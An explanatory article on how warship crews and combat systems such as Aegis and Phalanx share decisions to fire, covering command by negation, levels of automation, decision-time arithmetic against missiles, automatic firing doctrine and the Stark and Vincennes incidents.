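# Human decision-makers and AI decision support in naval command and control

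## How a warship decides to fire, and what "in the loop" means

Naval command and control is the direction of ships, aircraft and weapons at sea by the officers responsible for them. U.S. Navy doctrine defines command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action. Since the early 1960s, computers have taken over a growing share of the work. A modern warship fights with a combat system, which links sensors, computers, displays and weapons. The main example is the American Aegis. Depending on how the crew sets it, a combat system can report a contact, suggest an identity for it, rank it as a threat, recommend a weapon or fire one. Software that informs or recommends but leaves the action to a person is called a decision aid.

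Much of the argument about these systems concerns the moment when somebody approves a shot or lets it happen. That moment comes late in a long sequence, and errors can occur at any earlier step. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people aboard. A person decided to fire, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the ship's sensors had collected accurate data.

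### The combat information centre

Until the Second World War, a captain fought from the bridge, where he could see and hear most of what mattered. Radar and sonar then produced information that nobody on a bridge could plot and combine fast enough to use. The US Navy responded by creating the combat information centre, a compartment where the crew assembles sensor data and decides whether to fire. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, a 2025 article in the *Australian Army Journal*, the centre came into common use on American ships during the Eastern Solomons campaign of 1942, and allied navies copied it. *Division Officer Training*, an older US Navy information sheet for junior officers, lists five jobs for the centre: gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. This information includes lookouts' sightings, intelligence reports and weather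 forecasts as well as radar data.

The commanding officer answers for everything the ship does, and delegating authority does not remove that responsibility (US Navy Regulations, *The Commanding Officer*). The commanding officer appoints a tactical action officer in writing to use the weapons and defend the ship on their behalf, and usually grants this officer authority to release weapons. The US Navy prepares officers for the job on Aegis ships with a nine-week course in a mock combat information centre. *This is the TAO* (Okerman, 2019) describes the tactical action officer on the carrier John C. Stennis managing the flow of information from the middle of the equivalent compartment.

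Two more posts matter for aircraft. The anti-air warfare coordinator runs the team that watches the sky, and passes its findings and recommendations up to the tactical action officer and the captain. The identification operator, who works lower down in that team, queries contacts and helps to settle what each one is. (On the Vincennes this post had the title of identification supervisor.)

### One aircraft, from detection to assessment

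*Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, part of a US Navy training manual, describes an imaginary aircraft approaching a cruiser about 300 nautical miles off the coast of a hostile "Nation Q". The reader plays the tactical action officer. The scenario is simplified for training, but it covers the whole sequence from detection to engagement.

The first sign is an alarm from the electronic warfare equipment, which has picked up a radar signal from the direction of Nation Q. The computer compares the signal with radar characteristics in its memory and puts a symbol on the display along the line the signal came from. The tactical action officer tells the captain. Moments later the long-range search radar gets a faint echo at the limit of its range, which gives the distance that the signal alone could not.

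As the aircraft comes closer, another radar also measures its height. The ship now has a track, which is the computer's record of one detected object, with its number, position, course, speed and assigned identity. *Division Officer Training* describes an older arrangement in which operators called detector-trackers work under a supervisor, who is responsible for the accuracy of the contact data. Aegis can follow many targets at once and send its results to other ships automatically.

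Ships in a group share contacts over data links, which are radio channels between their computers. Link 11 was the standard data link for decades. Every ship reports positions relative to one agreed geographic point, so a contact 30 miles west and 100 miles north of that point appears in the same place on every display. A ship can therefore act on an aircraft that its own radar has not found. It can also act on another crew's mistake, because an identity entered wrongly on one ship looks the same as a correct one on the others.

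The manual covers identification in one sentence because the aircraft's radar matches a type that Nation Q uses for attacks on ships. If the pilot had left the radar off, the identification operator would turn to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a military or civil code. Normally only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not show whether an aircraft is military or civilian.

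A Mode II reply still leaves some doubt about an aircraft's identity. The Department of Defense investigators found that Iranian military aircraft had answered in every mode, sometimes while flying along commercial routes, and that airliners had changed modes and codes while crossing the Gulf. Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 had not answered in any mode. Replies could also be matched to the wrong aircraft. An IFF console accepts replies from a chosen band of distance, called the range gate, and on the Vincennes this gate did not follow the aircraft that the operator had selected. Unless the operator moved the gate by hand, the console could attach another aircraft's reply to the track.

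The crew can also radio an aircraft and ask it to identify itself. American ships in the Gulf called unknown aircraft on the military and international distress frequencies, though the investigators noted that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The Aegis combat system could not resolve conflicting evidence about an aircraft's identity. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained a matter for human judgment.

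The next step is threat assessment. In the manual's example, an operator reports that the aircraft's radar has stopped searching and is now following a single target, which indicates that a missile launch is imminent. The tactical action officer compares this with the rules of engagement, the orders stating when and against what a force may use weapons. Such rules commonly distinguish a hostile act, such as firing, from hostile intent, meaning signs that an attack is about to come. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the United States revised its rules for the Gulf to stress that captains did not have to wait for the first shot. A computer can measure speed, height and distance, but the rules depend on intent, which the crew has to infer.

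The tactical action officer judges that the aircraft has hostile intent, chooses a surface-to-air missile and informs the officer who coordinates air defence for the whole group. The computer uses the aircraft's course and speed to calculate where the missile would meet it, and the tactical action officer hears that the weapon system has locked on. The tactical action officer then authorises "batteries release" and the missile leaves the ship. On the Vincennes, launching required turning a key, which the captain did himself. The ship's sensors track the missile and the aircraft while guidance commands keep the missile on course.

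Then the crew has to work out whether the missile hit. In the manual's example, the radar tracks the aircraft down into the sea, and the aircraft's signals stop. If the missile had missed, somebody would have had to order another shot with the aircraft closer.

### Command by negation

A captain who had to approve each of those steps would soon fall behind, particularly with several aircraft in the air. Navies therefore use command by negation, which Australians call command by veto. Subordinates act unless the commander objects, and a subordinate who announces an intention may treat silence as approval. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* defines the practice as authority that a commander delegates within set limits to speed up decisions, and that the delegate exercises in the commander's presence, either physically or over a communication circuit.

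Delegation at sea is much older than this. For centuries a captain beyond the horizon had to use his own judgment because nobody could reach him. In 1788 Arthur Phillip, under orders to found a colony at Botany Bay, inspected the site and chose Sydney Cove instead. In 1940 Captain John Collins took HMAS Sydney into the Battle of Cape Spada without reporting his position or intentions to his headquarters, or even to the British destroyers already in contact with the enemy. Modern doctrine calls this mission command, in which the superior sets the aim and lets the subordinate decide how to achieve it. Kikuchi, in *Navy and Air Force Doctrines and Operational Concepts*, reports that the US Navy has formally adopted the term in recent years, partly because it expects China to attack its communications in a war.

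Command by negation is different because the superior is present and could object. The Australian article dates it to between the Second World War and the 1950s, when aircraft and then guided weapons made it impossible for one person to stay available and well informed around the clock. Captains began letting warfare officers decide on the use of weapons, and stepped in only to change or stop a decision. Officers were therefore already treating a superior's silence as consent before digital combat systems went to sea.

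The US Navy later organised whole fleets on this principle. Its composite warfare commander concept puts separate commanders in charge of the air, surface and undersea fights, under one overall commander. The U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986) credits the concept to Captain Stuart D. Landersman. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes the aim as a command structure that reacts quickly and survives damage.

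Command by negation depends on the commander knowing enough to object. General George Crist, who reviewed the Vincennes investigation, observed that it made Captain Will Rogers rely even more on his anti-air adviser, because Rogers did not usually read the console data himself. A commander in that position can veto an action only if he has some reason to doubt it, and he has to get that information through the people he would be overruling.

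### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in controlling an automated weapon. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves each engagement (the act of directing a weapon at a particular track). With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is active. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War, for example, waited under water and released a homing torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine.

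A single ship can work in more than one of these ways. On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, which carry Aegis, a crew member programs the system in advance either to recommend a missile shot or to fire when a threat meets certain parameters. If it is set to fire, it launches the missile unless someone intervenes.

This looks like command by negation with software in the subordinate's place, and the Australian article treats it as an extension of the same idea. In both cases, the commander has to notice a mistake in time to stop it. The comparison fits the subordinate less well, because a warfare officer may hesitate over something unforeseen, whereas the system responds as programmed. Some of the human judgment therefore happens earlier, when a person chooses the parameters without knowing which aircraft will meet them.

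The three phrases are coarse, and engineers often use a finer scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised it in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and Sheridan published a revised version with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. It has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
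4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

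A crew that plots contacts by hand and chooses its weapon unaided is at level 1. Aegis is at level 5 when it recommends a shot and waits for approval, and at level 6 when it will fire unless somebody stops it. The line between being in the loop and on the loop therefore falls between levels 5 and 6. Level 6 works much like level 7 if the time for a veto is shorter than a person needs to understand the display. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study at the Naval Postgraduate School that used the scale to analyse air and missile defence. That study concluded that the right amount of automation depends on the threat and increases as the time to respond shrinks.

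### Why one label cannot describe a ship

*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues) divides an engagement into 28 functions, with separate entries for "classify", "identify", "determine time available", "verify rules of engagement" and "issue order". Designers choose a level of automation for each function and often keep a person involved in the riskier ones.

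In the manual's aircraft example, the computer recognised the radar signal and calculated the intercept point without human input. A person inferred hostile intent, and the launch required a person's order. Calling that ship "human in the loop" is therefore accurate for the launch but wrong for much of what led up to it.

In other cases, identification is manual and firing is automatic. An operator assigns a track's identity by hand, and the ship automatically engages any track with that identity and certain other features under a doctrine statement (an if-then rule that the crew has set in the combat system). A mistake by the operator can then lead to a launch with no further human decision, unless somebody catches it and intervenes.

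The human role also differs between weapons on the same ship. When Captain Rogers turned his key, one of the Vincennes's two close-in guns, radar-directed weapons for last-ditch defence, was out of order. The other was in its automatic anti-air mode with a "hold fire" setting on. For a Tomahawk cruise missile, higher headquarters plans and approves the strike, and the ship is responsible only for safe flight over water. In Australian practice, the captain never delegates the launch to a warfare officer. Officers' freedom in other matters depends on the threat, the readiness of the weapons and whether the captain is in the room. A useful description of the human role therefore has to name the function, the weapon and its setting at the time.

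### Automation bias and under-reliance

A person in the sequence may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. This can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine gave no alert, such as an aircraft turning towards the ship. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong output despite having better evidence, for example by accepting a "hostile" label on a track whose height and course, shown on the same console, fit an airliner's.

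Under-reliance is the opposite failing, in which a crew ignores, rejects or switches off a machine that would have been right. A crew that has sat through many false alarms may dismiss a real one. Training against one failing can cause the other. For example, warning crews to distrust the display can correct over-reliance but lead to under-reliance.

Burns and colleagues use the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing to explain one reason people stop checking the computer's recommendations. Simon argued that decision-makers with limited time and knowledge tend to take the first option that seems good enough. In a combat information centre, the computer may well be the first to offer an option.

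Neither failing can be identified from the outcome alone. Burns and colleagues insist on judging the quality of a decision separately from its outcome, because a sound decision on the available information can still end badly. An operator who checks the height, the IFF reply and the flight schedule before accepting a wrong identity has made a mistake without showing automation bias. One who accepts a correct identity without checking may well have shown that bias, but no accident inquiry will record it because no accident followed.

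## How much time a crew has

A crew can check a track only for as long as the threat allows, which may be a few seconds or several days. According to Johnson and colleagues, the limit depends on the threat's speed, the reach of sensors and weapons, the geometry, and the number of threats arriving together. For a single missile, a short calculation gives the time available. Navies keep the true values for their own ships secret, so the figures below are rounded from public information and don't describe any particular ship or missile.

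### The radar horizon

Naval radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, while the Earth curves away beneath them. A missile flying just above the waves therefore stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. If the antenna is h₁ metres above the sea and the missile h₂ metres, the radar can see the missile from a distance in kilometres of about

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Each term is the distance from one of those heights to the horizon. For a height h on a sphere of radius R, that distance is close to √(2Rh). Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius of about 8,500 km, a third larger than the Earth's actual radius. With that radius and h in metres, the distance is 4.12√h kilometres.

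An antenna at 20 m has its horizon at 18.4 km, and a missile flying at 5 m adds another 9.2 km, so the ship can first detect the missile at about 28 km. Horizon distance grows with the square root of antenna height, so raising the antenna by half, to 30 m, adds only 4 km.

Under ordinary conditions, 28 km is the maximum detection range. Humid air just above the sea can bend radar waves more than usual, so a ship sometimes detects a missile beyond the calculated range and sometimes misses one well inside it. Small missiles return weak echoes, and nearby land fills the display with false ones. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne expected a heat sensor aimed at the horizon to detect some supersonic missiles at nearly twice the range of the surveillance radars then in service. So those radars must often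 have detected such missiles only when they were well inside the horizon.

### From detection range to decision time

The time left for people to decide is

decision time = (detection range − closest acceptable intercept range) ÷ missile speed − time to form a track − interceptor flight time

The closest acceptable intercept range is set by the risk that debris from a missile destroyed too near the ship will still hit it. If that limit is 5 km, the missile has 22.6 km to cover between detection and the last acceptable intercept. This example also assumes that the radar and computer take 10 seconds to form a reliable track and that the interceptor takes 7 seconds to fly out to 5 km.

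A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 75 seconds to arrive. The track and the interceptor take up 17 of those seconds, which leaves the crew about 58. At 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile takes 27 seconds and the crew has about 10. The second missile is less than three times as fast but leaves the crew about a sixth of the time, because the 17 seconds are the same at both speeds.

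In those 10 seconds somebody has to notice the alert, judge what the track is, compare it with the rules of engagement and give the order. Faster equipment helps more here than faster people could. Ousborne described radar improvements that would cut the time to form a track from several seconds to less than one. If forming a track in this example took one second instead of 10, the crew facing the supersonic missile would have 19 seconds to respond instead of 10.

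### Several missiles at once

Suppose a person needs 10 seconds to approve an engagement and can approve only one at a time. Eight missiles cross the horizon together at 300 m/s. In 58 seconds the crew can approve five engagements, so the last three missiles pass the 5 km limit without being intercepted. If the missiles fly at 850 m/s, the crew has just enough time to approve one engagement.

The problem is easier when the missiles are spaced out. If they appear 5 seconds apart, the crew has 58 seconds from the moment each one appears, but approvals still fall another 5 seconds behind with every arrival. The tenth approval is finished after 100 seconds, 3 seconds before its deadline, and the eleventh is 2 seconds late. With gaps of 10 seconds or more, one person could in principle keep up for as long as the attack lasted.

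Attackers benefit from closing the gaps between missile arrivals. Ousborne reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that adjusted their thrust or route to arrive almost simultaneously. He also identified a second bottleneck: many ships have few fire-control channels, the radar beams that guide interceptors in their last seconds of flight. A ship with too few channels would still struggle to defend itself even if every approval were instant.

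If a person approves all eight missiles as a group, one 10-second decision can cover them and leave 48 seconds over, but the person has then spent little more than a second on each track. If the computer has wrongly put a friendly aircraft in the group, the approval covers that too. Grouping can also help a crew see such a problem. *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support* (Chalmers, 1998), a Canadian defence research report on frigates, describes operators who look at contacts together and notice that a friendly one lies in the line of fire.

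A crew can also set a doctrine statement before the raid begins. The ship then needs no approvals during the raid and can engage as many missiles as its interceptors and channels allow, but nobody has checked the eight tracks.

### The cost of waiting

The 58 seconds end at the last useful moment to fire, so a crew that uses all of them gets one shot. The estimates that follow assume that it takes 5 seconds to see whether an interceptor has hit, and that interceptors keep the same average speed at longer range. To leave time for a second shot, the crew has to fire the first within about 41 seconds. If it fires as soon as it has a track, it has time for three shots. Against the 850 m/s missile, even an immediate decision doesn't leave time to see the result of one shot before firing another, so a crew that wants to use two interceptors must launch the second before it knows whether the first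 has hit.

How much this matters depends on how often interceptors miss. If each had a 70 per cent chance of a hit (an invented figure), 30 per cent of missiles would get through after one shot and 9 per cent after two. The final 17 seconds of deliberation would then more than triple the risk of a missile getting through. The true difference is probably smaller, since whatever made the first interceptor miss may well make the second miss too.

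If its interceptors miss, a ship has little left except its close-in guns. In January 2024 the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement then attacking ships in the Red Sea, fired a missile that came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). A missile at 300 m/s covers a nautical mile in about six seconds.

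Firing early also has risks. Chalmers writes that hesitation may let a missile hit the ship, while a fast reaction to something that only looks like a threat may kill the wrong people. A ship also has a limited supply of interceptors. To conserve them, the destroyer USS Carney shot at some targets with its 5-inch gun, which has a shorter reach than its missiles. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said the targets were predictable enough to allow this (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*).

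### Other threats, other clocks

Warships face other threats besides sea-skimming missiles. In an interview for Janes' *In Red Sea, US Navy battles missiles, unmanned threats and misinformation campaign*, Rear Admiral Marc Miguez listed ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, attack drones, and uncrewed surface and underwater vessels. The table applies the same kind of arithmetic to several threats. The exceptions are the ballistic missile, for which the table uses Robertson's estimate, and the planned strike.

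| Threat or task | Illustrative assumptions | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 850 m/s, first seen at 28 km | About 10 seconds |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile | Estimate by USS Carney's captain | 9 to 20 seconds |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s, first seen at 28 km | About 58 seconds |
| Aircraft at high altitude | 250 m/s, first seen at 300 km, interception needed by 100 km | About 11 minutes |
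| Slow attack drone | 50 m/s at a height of 50 m, first seen at 48 km | About 14 minutes |
| Submarine contact | Closing at 5 m/s from 30 km, dangerous at 10 km | Over an hour |
| Planned strike on land | The attacker chooses the moment | Hours to days |

A ballistic missile climbs so high that the horizon hardly limits a ship's view of it. One fired from 300 km away is in the air for roughly four minutes. Robertson's much shorter figure covers everything the crew had to do "from start to finish", which meant determining whether the missile was inbound, whether the ship's weapons could reach it, and whether anyone was still out on deck. The figure is an estimate Robertson gave to reporters, but it draws on the experience of a captain whose ship had been in 51 engagements.

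Newer weapons may make the first of those questions harder to answer. In early September 2026, Iran fired ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads at American warships at least three times within a week, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *Dangerous gamble* (Stephen N R, 2026). US Central Command said the ships evaded them. A crew can work out early whether an ordinary warhead will fall near the ship, because its path is largely predictable. If the warhead can turn late in its flight, the crew stays uncertain for longer.

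The table uses a limit of 100 km for aircraft instead of 5 km because a pilot can release an anti-ship missile from much farther than 5 km away. An aircraft that takes off close to the ship leaves much less time, and the crew of the Vincennes had only a few minutes in 1988. A submarine contact can also become urgent without warning. A torpedo travelling at 25 m/s from 10 km away arrives in under seven minutes.

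A crew with minutes to decide can gather information beyond what is already on its display. Chalmers lists some options: sending a helicopter, asking another ship for information, or altering course and watching how the contact responds. A helicopter flying at 70 m/s needs nearly five minutes to reach a contact 20 km away. A crew has time for that with a slow drone or a suspicious boat, but not with a sea-skimming missile.

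A crew in a long battle may not be under constant time pressure. On 19 October 2023 the Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles over 10 hours, according to the US Navy. That averages about one every half hour, although such weapons may arrive in clusters. In a fight like that, fatigue and a shrinking stock of missiles are likely to matter more than the 10 seconds an approval takes.

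A ship's crew may face several of these time limits in a single deployment. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles in the Middle East in 2026, and launched dozens of Tomahawks at Iranian targets between February and August. The incoming missiles determined how quickly the crew had to respond, while the American side chose when to launch the Tomahawks.

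### What buys time

Raising the radar adds the most time. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 m above the ship can see a missile flying at 5 m from about 235 km away. On the earlier assumptions, the crew would have over 4 minutes against the 850 m/s missile and more than 12 against the slower one. The ship cannot always shoot that early, because an interceptor that needs the ship's own radar beam in the last part of its flight cannot hit a target still below the ship's horizon. But the crew can identify the track, clear the deck and agree on a response before the missile crosses that horizon.

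Another ship closer to the threat can provide similar warning over a data link. Chalmers cautions that linked data are generally less timely than the ship's own, which makes it harder to tell whether two reports concern the same object. A missile at 850 m/s moves more than 4 km in 5 seconds, so an old position is of little use unless the computer corrects for the delay.

Ousborne warned that truck-mounted launchers could fire and move before aircraft found them. If a missile first appears over a coast 20 km away, the same calculation gives the crew 33 seconds at 300 m/s and less than one second at 850 m/s. Moving the ship farther out gives the captain more time to decide, but it sometimes compromises the mission that brought the ship inshore.

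Decoys such as flares, radio transmitters and clouds of metal strips draw the missile's seeker away from the ship. They do not slow the missile, but they give the crew another chance if the interceptors miss. How well they work depends on the wind, the ship's heading and the direction of the attack, and they can interfere with the ship's own missiles if nobody coordinates the two.

### Where the clock justifies automation

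The case for letting software act depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how many seconds the crew has. An interceptor launched at an airliner kills everyone aboard, whereas a decoy launched at a false alarm is only wasted. Automatic tracking, warnings and decoy launches save time at fairly low risk, so a crew can accept them even when it has minutes to spare.

The argument for automating lethal fire because crews have too little time to decide is strongest for very fast, very low missiles. A person has perhaps 10 seconds to respond, and few innocent objects could be mistaken for the missile. No airliner flies at 850 m/s, 5 m above the sea, so speed and height provide much of the identification. The argument is much weaker for a high-flying aircraft, because its speed and height may fit a civil flight as well as an attack, and the crew usually has minutes to find out which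 it is. The speed of missiles therefore does not justify automating fire against such aircraft.

A subsonic missile is harder to identify because its speed overlaps with that of military jets, including friendly ones, so a person has reason to check the track. The crew has nearly a minute to check a single track, but less time for each if eight arrive at once and each needs a separate approval. Ousborne's answer for crowded coastal waters, where the rules of engagement are complicated, was to let operators use "preestablished doctrine" to fit the combat system to the situation in advance.

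## Automatic firing modes and the choice to switch them on

An Aegis crew prepares its doctrine as a set of separate statements and can switch each one on or off. Most of them fire nothing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe five kinds:

- IFF doctrine automatically sends an IFF query to aircraft inside an area that the crew has chosen.
- Identification doctrine labels a track as friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF reply.
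- Drop-Track doctrine removes tracks that meet set criteria for being false, such as echoes from bad weather.
- Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence weapon) picks out threatening tracks and alerts an operator, who engages them by hand.
- Auto-Special fires at any track that meets set conditions, unless a person halts the engagement.

Rules that don't launch missiles still affect what the crew sees. A Drop-Track rule with loose criteria could delete a real drone whose echo is as slow and faint as a rain cloud's, and few operators would look for a symbol that had disappeared. An identification rule labels a track, and both the firing rules and the operators then act on that label.

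Published accounts differ on whether the ordinary automatic setting can fire without a person. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a public interview, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the Aegis ballistic missile defence programme, listed four modes: manual, semi-automatic, automatic and auto-special. He said that the computer suggests an action in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic it takes the engagement as far as the launch button and "in some cases can push the button". Kahn and colleagues write that the ordinary automatic setting, Auto SM, always requires a person to act before the ship fires. They relied on a 1991 training manual and a 2003 thesis, so later software may explain the difference. Both accounts include a setting at which the ship fires by itself, and Druggan said crews use it only in certain situations.

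On any setting, the ship can launch a missile only if the crew has also moved what Druggan called the fire integrity switch to "firing". A watchstander called the combat systems coordinator enters the doctrine statements and turns them on and off. The captain is responsible for the result, and Druggan said that "we can't blame the algorithm for a mishap."

Rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can trace afterwards how it was produced. A crew can therefore test an Aegis rule on paper before switching it on. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, contrasted such software with machine-learning systems, whose behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict.

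### One rule and three tracks

Suppose a destroyer is patrolling west of a hostile coast, and friendly jets cross that coast as they return from strikes. The crew activates two statements. These are invented and much simpler than real ones, whose values are secret.

*Identification: if a track comes from the east, flies faster than 200 m/s and gives no valid friendly or civil IFF reply, label it hostile.*

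*Firing, on Auto-Special: if a hostile track is within 30 km, below 100 m, faster than 250 m/s and heading for the ship, fire two missiles.*

Three tracks then approach from the east.

| | Anti-ship missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 m/s | 230 m/s | 260 m/s |
| Height | 5 m | 9,000 m | 60 m |
| IFF reply | None | Civil code | None, because the transponder is damaged |
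| Label | Hostile | Unknown | Hostile |
| Within 30 km and heading for the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Ship fires | No shot | Ship fires |

If the airliner's IFF reply failed to arrive, the identification rule would label it hostile, but its height and speed would still keep it outside the firing rule. The friendly jet lacks this protection because it is flying low and fast to avoid enemy radar. It resembles a missile in every respect that the firing rule covers, and without an IFF reply, nothing distinguishes it from one.

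Somebody in the combat information centre may know things that the two rules leave out, such as the jet's scheduled return time or a radio report from its pilot about damage. With the radar antenna 20 m above the sea, as in the earlier examples, the ship's radar can detect an aircraft flying at 60 m from about 50 km away. The jet takes 78 seconds to fly from there to the 30 km limit. If the radar needs 10 seconds to form a track, the crew has 68 seconds to correct the label before the ship fires. The missile first appears at 28 km, already inside the limit, so the ship fires as soon as it has a track.

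In this example, the crew has more than a minute to veto the shot at the friendly jet and almost no time to veto the shot at the missile, which is roughly what a captain would want. But the veto saves the jet only if somebody examines its track in that time, and nothing prompts anyone to do so, since the display labels the jet hostile, as it would a real attacker.

If the crew used Auto SM instead, the computer would flag the missile and the friendly jet, then wait for an operator to approve each shot. This is a safeguard if the operator checks the schedule or calls the aircraft. An operator who looked only at the label would approve both shots, so the jet would be lost under either setting.

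The procedures sailors follow can contain the same rule as the software. The 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who was short of time and followed the manual would have treated the damaged jet as the identification rule did. Kahn and colleagues cite the manual as evidence that the Navy favours human decisions, and several sailors work on identifying a track even when an automatic mode is on. The sailors' involvement protects the jet only to the extent that they use information the rule leaves out.

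The crew could lower the rule's height limit from 100 m to 30 m. This would spare the jet, but it would also spare a missile that cruises at 50 m and descends near the end of its flight. The crew could instead exempt a corridor for returning friendly aircraft, but then the ship would not fire automatically at a missile that happened to fly through it. Adding a condition narrows the set of tracks that the ship will engage, and some of the excluded tracks may be attackers.

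Whoever chose 100 m therefore made part of the decision about the jet. If the crew activated the rule at eight in the morning and the jet came back at three in the afternoon, that part of the decision was seven hours old. The decision to activate the rule depended on a forecast that anything low, fast, silent and inbound from the east during those hours would be an enemy. To make that forecast well, a captain must know where friendly aircraft will fly and revise it when their plans change.

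### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx has a narrower job than Aegis and depends less on the rest of the ship. It is a 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels, and its search and tracking radars sit on the same mount. Most weapons need separate equipment to find, evaluate and track a target and to check whether it has been hit. According to the U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, Phalanx does all of this itself and also ceases fire. General Dynamics' sales brochure *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024) calls it the only close-in weapon in service that can do the whole sequence without human help. The makers of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun describe their product similarly, so that claim deserves some caution.

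The Phalanx gun's computer assesses a contact by its movement. It discards anything moving away from the ship. For an approaching contact, it calculates whether the contact is heading for the ship or could still turn and hit it, and whether the contact's speed is between a minimum and a maximum. Operators can adjust some of these limits. Phalanx does not use IFF, so it treats a friendly aircraft that moves like a missile as a missile.

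In automatic mode the gun fires at any contact that meets the criteria. In manual mode it searches and tracks in the same way but stops at a "recommend fire" signal, and an operator in the combat information centre or at a panel near the gun must press the button to fire. A hold-fire control stops the gun from firing while the radars keep working. An operator can also make the gun abandon a target.

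Naval Gazing, a hobbyist's site on warships, gives the system's reaction time to a new target as about three seconds and the range at which it opens fire as about 2,000 yards. A missile covers that distance in six seconds at 300 m/s and in just over two at 850 m/s. An operator in manual mode who takes two seconds to respond to the signal loses a third of the gun's firing time against the slower missile and nearly all of it against the faster one. Manual mode is workable against a subsonic missile if the operator is already watching the panel.

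Firing by mistake also uses up ammunition. The brochure gives a magazine of 1,550 rounds and a top firing rate of 4,500 a minute, so the magazine lasts about 21 seconds of continuous fire at that rate.

### Stark and Hanit: defences that were not ready

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes the minutes before the first hit. At 21:02 the aircraft's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. At 21:03 a radar operator asked the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, for permission to warn the pilot, and Moncrief said to wait. At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and for two minutes nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The pilot fired the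 first missile at 21:07 and the second about a minute later. At about 21:08 the crew armed the decoy launchers and moved the Phalanx, which had been off, to standby. The first missile struck at 21:09.

Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters a few days later that the crew had been switching the gun from manual to automatic (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). By either account, it did not reach automatic in time. Brindel also said that the crew had only a few seconds after a lookout saw the missile. That may well be true, but the sighting is a late point to count from, because the Mirage had turned towards the ship four minutes before the impact.

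One reason for the choice of mode was that Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and American radar-plane crews called them "strike support" instead of "hostile". Over the previous nine months the Iraqi air force had flown 330 such missions and hit 40 ships without attacking an American warship. Another reason was that Iraq was nearly an ally, and shooting down one of its aircraft would have been a serious political failure. The Naval Institute's article suggests that the crew's arrival briefings encouraged restraint, even though they also warned of attacks by mistake.

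The main operator of the electronic warfare console had also switched off the alarm that sounds for an incoming missile, because it went off too easily and interrupted other work. This is the kind of under-reliance that false alarms produce. Neither of the console's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen, so nobody knows whether the alarm would have sounded.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987). Sharp concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship before it was hit (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). The Navy let Brindel and Moncrief resign without courts-martial. Brindel disputed Sharp's finding in a published letter, admitting faults in the watch but blaming radars and electronics that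 "did not function as advertised" (Los Angeles Times, *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*).

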